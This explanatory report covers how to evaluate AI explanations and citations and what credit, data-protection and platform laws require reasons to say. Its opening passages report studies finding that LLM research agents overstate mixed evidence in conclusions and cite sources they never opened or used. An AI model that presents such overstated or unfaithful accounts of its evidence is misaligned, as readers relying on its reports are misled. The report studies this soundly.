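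Checking citations one at a time can also miss a misleading conclusion. Suppose two studies find that compost sales rise after mild winters in the south of a country, and a third finds no effect in the north. A report could cite the first two accurately and still mislead by concluding that "mild winters raise compost sales". *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this smoothing. Its method uses one AI agent to look for support in the cited documents and another to look for exceptions and contradictions, then scores each conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5.

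One study tested seven systems on four sets of questions. For every system on every set, at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more, meaning they materially overstated the evidence. The share was lowest for two GPT-5.6 models and highest for Gemini Deep Research, at 85% to 93%. One of the GPT-5.6 models opened only 19% of the pages it cited, so even the better systems may rely heavily on search-result snippets.

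None of these scores shows whether the model used the source it cited. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model can already name the capital of Germany and cites a document that happens to contain the same answer. The citation is unfaithful because the model did not use the document to answer, but it still counts fully towards precision.

Tests that change the documents can expose such citations, but they need a careful baseline. Khan and Bhuyan checked whether words planted in a passage reappeared in the model's next answer. The same words appeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nothing had been planted, because the model tended to repeat itself, so Khan and Bhuyan did not treat their reappearance as a sign that the model had used the passage.

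### What people decide

An engineer deciding whether to stop a production line cares most about whether the explanation leads to better decisions. The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right. Overreliance can be measured as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) shows why researchers should not confuse how much people rely on an AI with how well they decide. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice on ten decisions and is right on seven, and a person follows the advice seven of the ten times. If she follows the seven right answers and overrides the three wrong ones, she gets all ten decisions right. If she follows the three wrong answers and four of the right ones, and overrides the other three, she gets only four right.

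Their definitions also lead to a simple rule for when a person improves on the AI:

final accuracy − AI accuracy = correct overrides − wrong overrides

An explanation that makes her override more often helps only if it adds more correct overrides than wrong ones.

Accuracy alone can also mislead, because it can rise when people simply accept more advice. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures that separate success in following correct advice from success in rejecting wrong advice. People decide once before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which they switch to the right answer, out of those where they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which they keep the right answer, out of those where they were right at first and the AI was wrong. The ideal is 1 for both.

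Suppose an engineer decides whether each of 100 machines needs an inspection. She sees the AI's advice and changes her mind only when they disagree:

| First decisions | Cases | Right at the end, advice only | Right at the end, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| AI right, engineer wrong | 25 | 20 | 24 |
| Engineer right, AI wrong | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 0 | 0 |
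| Total | 100 | 71 | 72 |

With advice only, her relative AI reliance is 20/25 = 0.80 and her relative self-reliance is 6/15 = 0.40. The explanation raises the first to 0.96 and lowers the second to 0.20. Her accuracy improves by one decision in a hundred, but her overreliance rises from 24 to 27 of the AI's 30 wrong answers. Looking only at accuracy, the company would conclude that the explanation helped her judge the advice, when it mostly made her accept more of it.

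These measures require people to give an answer before they see the AI's advice. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may then stick to that answer, and that many real systems show the advice immediately. The company would learn more about ordinary use by showing engineers the advice immediately and comparing their decisions with those of a group that had no AI.

### When easier tests mislead

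Experiments on real decisions are expensive, so researchers often ask people to predict the AI's answers or to rate the explanations. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether these substitutes give the same results.

One study used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. In the substitute task, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's advice.

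People who predicted the AI's decisions trusted it slightly more when it showed similar meals than when it listed ingredients, and 62% said they would prefer to use the version that showed meals. They predicted equally well with both kinds of explanation. In the real task, people trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred that version. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw ingredients got 48% of the answers right, compared with 63% for people who saw similar meals. When the AI was right, the two groups' accuracy did not clearly differ.

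A designer who relied on the substitute task would have picked the better explanation, but for a poor reason, since the predictions showed no difference between the two. Ratings from the real task would have led the designer to pick the worse one. The photographs probably helped because people could compare them with the meal. In one example, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who looked at the photographs of four similar meals could see that they showed different food from the meal.

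Either kind of explanation raised accuracy from 68% to 74%, but the AI alone was right 75% of the time. The experiment also had fewer than 20 people in each comparison group, although Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

Asking people to think aloud can also change the result. When 11 people did the real task this way, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the substitute task. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that talking made them think harder about the explanations. An engineer with a dozen warnings to clear before her shift ends is unlikely to talk through each one, so she may not think about the explanations as carefully.

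### Two control groups

A result also depends on what the researchers compare the explanation with. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found that across 33 comparisons, people who had an AI with explanations did better than people who had no AI by 0.59 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. But in 11 comparisons with people who had the AI's advice and no explanation, the difference was only 0.07 standard deviations and could easily have been zero. Most of the benefit apparently came from the advice, so a study of explanations needs a group that sees the AI's answer without any reason.

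It also needs a group that sees a placebic explanation. Consider how often people decide correctly in two imaginary studies:

| | No explanation | Placebic explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Study B | 70% | 62% | 70% |

In study A, any sentence phrased as a reason helps as much as the real explanation, perhaps because it makes people pause. Without the placebic group, the researchers would attribute the five-point gain to the explanation's content. In study B, the real explanation has no effect, but without the group that received no explanation, it would appear to help by eight points.

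The measured effect of an explanation depends on what it is compared with. In the test by Shymanski and colleagues, useful explanations clearly reduced people's errors only when compared with empty ones. In Nourani, Roy and colleagues' *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), people used a system that recognises activities in videos. Those who saw inaccurate explanations did worse than both those who saw accurate ones and those who saw none. Without the group that saw no explanations, the experiment could not have shown that the inaccurate ones did harm.

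The placebic text should be written as carefully as the real explanation. It should be about as long, appear in the same place and, unlike the one in the nutrition app, contain no promises.

### Language models as judges

Checking thousands of citations by hand is slow, so researchers now often have a language model do it. The figures in *Cited but Not Verified* and the smoothing scores from Singha Roy and colleagues both come from models that grade other models' work.

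*Cited but Not Verified* notes that earlier research found systematic biases in language-model judges. They can favour an answer because of its position, because it is longer, or because they wrote it. The preference for length is a particular problem when testing whether a longer explanation is better. A judge that only picks the more convincing explanation measures plausibility, and people may not agree with its choice.

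A narrower question, such as whether a page states a particular number, is safer because the model's verdict depends less on taste and people can check a sample of the verdicts. *Cited but Not Verified* adjusted its judge after a review of 50 to 100 judgements. A sample that size can expose gross faults but leaves the judge's accuracy uncertain. If a judge agreed with people on 45 of 50 cases, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. A gap of a few points between two models might therefore come from the judge.

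The smoothing scores are harder for the judge to assign, because how far a conclusion overstates mixed evidence is a matter of degree, and careful people could disagree. Models also pick out the conclusions and collect the evidence, so an error at any step can affect the score. The large gap between Gemini Deep Research and the GPT-5.6 models is probably real, but the exact percentages are less certain.

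Measurements that use language models are more reliable when the result doesn't depend on the models' opinions. Karvonen and colleagues let a model propose causes, but they counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if the measured rate moved by at least 50 percentage points. A model that investigated poorly would find fewer interesting causes, but it could not make a failed edit count as a success. Similarly, Mayne and colleagues had models predict another model's answers and could compare each prediction with the answer that model then gave.

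Models are imperfect substitutes for human readers because they may pick up details that a person would miss or ignore. Zhu and colleagues found only moderate agreement between models and students who judged the same mathematical answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models, with and without explanations, which is a sensible way to test whether models can stand in for people.

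For the machine warning, a short program can recount the records to check whether 19 of the 25 machines failed, so the company doesn't need a language model for this. Engineers can judge whether the machines are similar enough to matter.

### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Result for "based on historical patterns" |
|---|---|---|
| Is it liked? | Explanation Satisfaction Scale | May score as well as a useful reason |
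| Is it true to the system? | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Cannot be scored, because it cites no particular input |
| Is it true to the system? | Gain in predicting the system's answers | About zero |
| Is it supported? | Citation recall and precision | Recall is zero and precision is undefined, because it has no citations |
| Did the system use the source? | Changing or removing documents | Cannot be tested, because it names no document |
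| Is it useful? | Accuracy, overreliance, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, compared with both control groups | Needs an experiment, but gives the reader no grounds for telling right answers from wrong ones |

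## What law and official guidance require a reason to say

A bank that refuses someone a loan often has to explain why, so lawmakers and courts have had to decide when a reason is too general. American credit law has dealt with this since the 1970s, and the EU's highest court ruled on a similar question in 2025. A bank that gave only "based on historical patterns" as its reason would almost certainly break both sets of rules, although neither requires the bank to prove that the pattern exists.

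### Refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments. Congress wanted applicants to be told the specific reason, such as a recent job change or too much debt, not just that they did not meet the lender's standards.

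The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender to state the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. Citing "internal standards or policies" or a failed credit score is not enough.

The official comments on this section also require the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. If she passed the automatic scoring and a member of staff then turned her down, the reasons must come from the staff member's review. Under a similar rule, the stock-ordering assistant would have to mention the shelf limit whenever it had determined the order.

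A reason can meet these requirements and still tell the applicant very little. The lender may write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against her. It can also leave the reasons out of its first letter if it tells her she has 60 days to ask for them.

The lender also has some choice about which reasons to call principal. Suppose it awards points for three factors and requires a total of 100, and an applicant scores 70:

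| | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 10 | 25 | 30 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 32 | 50 |
| Payment history | 40 | 45 | 48 |

The comments accept either average as a comparison. Her largest shortfall is on time in her job (15 points) when she is compared with people who just passed, but on debts (30 points) when she is compared with all applicants, so the lender could put either reason first. As with SHAP, which reason comes first depends on a baseline that the reader never sees.

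### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB (2022) confirmed in Circular 2022-03 that these duties apply to lenders who use complex algorithms. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that this includes lenders whose models are too opaque for them to identify the reasons. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders cannot tick a reason on its sample forms when none of the listed reasons is accurate. It added that "purchasing history" would probably be too vague if a lender had cut someone's credit because of where she shopped.

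Neither circular is in effect, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* shows. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* quotes the notice, in which acting director Russell Vought called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but told the agency not to enforce or rely on the documents during its review.

The Act and Regulation B still require specific and accurate reasons, so lenders' duties have changed less than the withdrawal suggests. In the Federal Reserve's version of the regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a comment on the sample forms states that ticking the closest reason is not enough. A lender that considers only references from banks, for example, should write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references". The withdrawal probably matters most for the advice about purchasing history,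 which called for more detail than the comment that accepts "length of residence", so a lender could now argue more easily that a two-word reason is enough.

The CFPB has since changed other parts of Regulation B. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal. One removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group more than others. An applicant may still learn that a factor counted against her, but it will be harder to use that in a discrimination claim. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a lawsuit against the changes on 29 October.

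The federal Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) also gives banks guidance on AI. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group Better Markets says this guidance ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons.

Colorado will require more than the federal rules do. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes. *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state has adopted rules covering those two businesses. A customer could use Colorado's law to discover that the bank had the wrong income for her. She would not see other borrowers' records, so she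 could not check whether people with her income usually repay.

### "Meaningful information" in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that scholars disagreed about whether this was a right to an explanation, because only a recital, part of the law's introductory text, explicitly mentions one.

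The case that clarified the matter began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria's automated assessment had found her credit inadequate. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had neither given her meaningful information nor properly explained why it could not. Another Austrian court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice.

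The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) requires a company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. A generic reference to patterns is easy to follow but also fails, because it identifies none of her data.

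The court suggested that a company could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, she might learn that the system would have accepted her if her monthly debt payments had been €700 instead of €900. She could then check whether she really pays €900 and decide whether to pay off some of the debt. She still wouldn't know whether people who pay €900 a month are more likely to miss a €10 phone bill.

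A company also can't refuse to explain just because the information is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure. The customer may therefore have to trust a court or authority that has seen more than she has.

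The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the judgment builds on the court's earlier SCHUFA ruling. That ruling treats a credit score as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. A scoring agency therefore can't avoid the duty to explain by saying that the mobile operator made the final choice.

Loan applicants in the EU gained a further right on 20 November 2026, when the new Consumer Credit Directive began to apply. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) explains that they can ask for a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and risks, and for a person to review the assessment. The GDPR right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, while the directive's right applies if automated processing was involved at all.

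### When Article 86 applies

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more kinds of decision, including hiring. If a company or public body relies on a high-risk AI system for a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect six days before that date, has caused some confusion. National Law Review reports that it moved the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. But the official text from the European Union postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2026 as the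 general start date, so Article 86 has formally applied since then.

Article 86 may have little practical effect yet. Article 6, which classifies hiring and credit-scoring systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections, so a company could argue that its system won't legally be high-risk until December 2027. Someone refused a job could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and that the list already exists.

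Article 111 may be a bigger obstacle, because the Act generally applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed sections take effect only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that keeps using its present credit-scoring system might therefore be exempt from Article 86 well beyond 2027, though the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive would still apply to its decisions.

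### Guidance from the UK and NIST

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. The guidance distinguishes a "rationale explanation", which gives the reasons for a decision in plain language, from a "data explanation", which covers what data went into the decision and how the organisation used it. These laws mostly leave that distinction implicit. A statement that a decision was "based on historical patterns" provides neither kind of explanation.

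The ICO lists four further types of explanation. One covers safety and performance, and would include the assistant's track record. The guidance isn't a binding code, and the ICO put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary principles in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. Under these principles, a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs. These explanations should be understandable to the system's intended users and correctly reflect how the system works. The system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has sufficient confidence in its output.

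The generic phrase arguably meets the first three NIST principles, since it gives a reason of sorts, and the reason is understandable to the manager and probably true. NIST recognises that a system can satisfy the first principle with an uninformative explanation. The fourth would make more difference, because it would stop the assistant from suggesting an order when there was too little sales history.

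### What platforms write when they must give reasons

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), when an online platform in the EU removes a post or restricts an account, it must give the user reasons that are "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". It must also send the reasons, without personal data, to a public database, which offers an unusual chance to see how companies carry out a duty to explain.

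*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined 131 million of these statements from ten days in November 2023. Platforms must fill in a field giving the facts and circumstances behind each decision. Google Shopping used the same text there in 99.5% of its statements, saying that it takes "various information into consideration", including product data and website quality. TikTok used a single sentence in 98.5% of its statements, saying in effect that it had acted on its own initiative. Facebook and Instagram reported only that the content or the account violated the terms of use.

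AliExpress showed that a platform can give more specific reasons at scale. It told one seller that a product resembled another brand's logo and design so closely that customers could confuse the two. The seller can compare them and dispute the resemblance.

Other fields in the database were sometimes more useful than the one for facts. Google Shopping recorded which rule a listing broke, and in 37% of cases the problem was a promotional overlay on the image, which a seller can check by looking at it. Facebook cited section 3.2 of its terms every time. Users may have received more detail than the database contains, since platforms must remove personal data before submitting a statement. Still, Facebook typically used only about 55 of the 5,000 characters available for the facts.

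These figures come from the first months of the database, but later research has not been much more favourable. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, cite a finding that nearly half of the platforms studied gave no meaningful information beyond a compulsory category. They suspect the form is part of the cause. Its catch-all category, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", includes nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories, so a platform can choose between two true labels, and the vaguer one may be safer.

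Ranucci and colleagues also had a language model sort passages from 447 policy documents into the form's categories. The catch-all was its most common choice, at 21.4%, although the model faced no legal risk. This is weak evidence, because in a sample of 75 passages a human reader agreed with only 12% of the model's catch-all choices.

Ranucci and colleagues also seem to misread an earlier finding by Kaushal and colleagues that 99.8% of decisions relied on the platform's own terms instead of the law. They treat this as the share that used the catch-all category, but the form records a decision's basis and its category separately. A platform can cite its terms and still choose a category such as "animal welfare".

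Experience with the DSA suggests that asking companies to be specific achieves little unless someone decides what counts as specific. Regulation B is clearer because it names phrases that are insufficient, but the CFPB still warned lenders in 2023 about choosing inaccurate reasons from a checklist.

### Contesting a decision and checking an answer

Most of these rules protect the person a decision is about, who may need different information than the person using the AI's advice does. For example, a bank might refuse an applicant because of an unpaid debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. The words "unpaid debt" may be all the applicant needs to prove the bank wrong.

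A loan officer deciding whether to follow the AI's advice already has the applicant's file. He would learn more from the default rates among similar borrowers and among all borrowers, and from how often the system has been right. Regulation B doesn't require any of these figures, and a description of the applicant's own data could not supply them. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that credit scoring should aim for decisions that can be justified, which is closer to what the officer needs.

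Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) accordingly sorts the Act's explanation duties partly by whom they address. But Article 13 is in one of the postponed sections, and a system that orders potting compost isn't high-risk, so the warehouse manager can't rely on it and will have to ask the developer for her sales figures.
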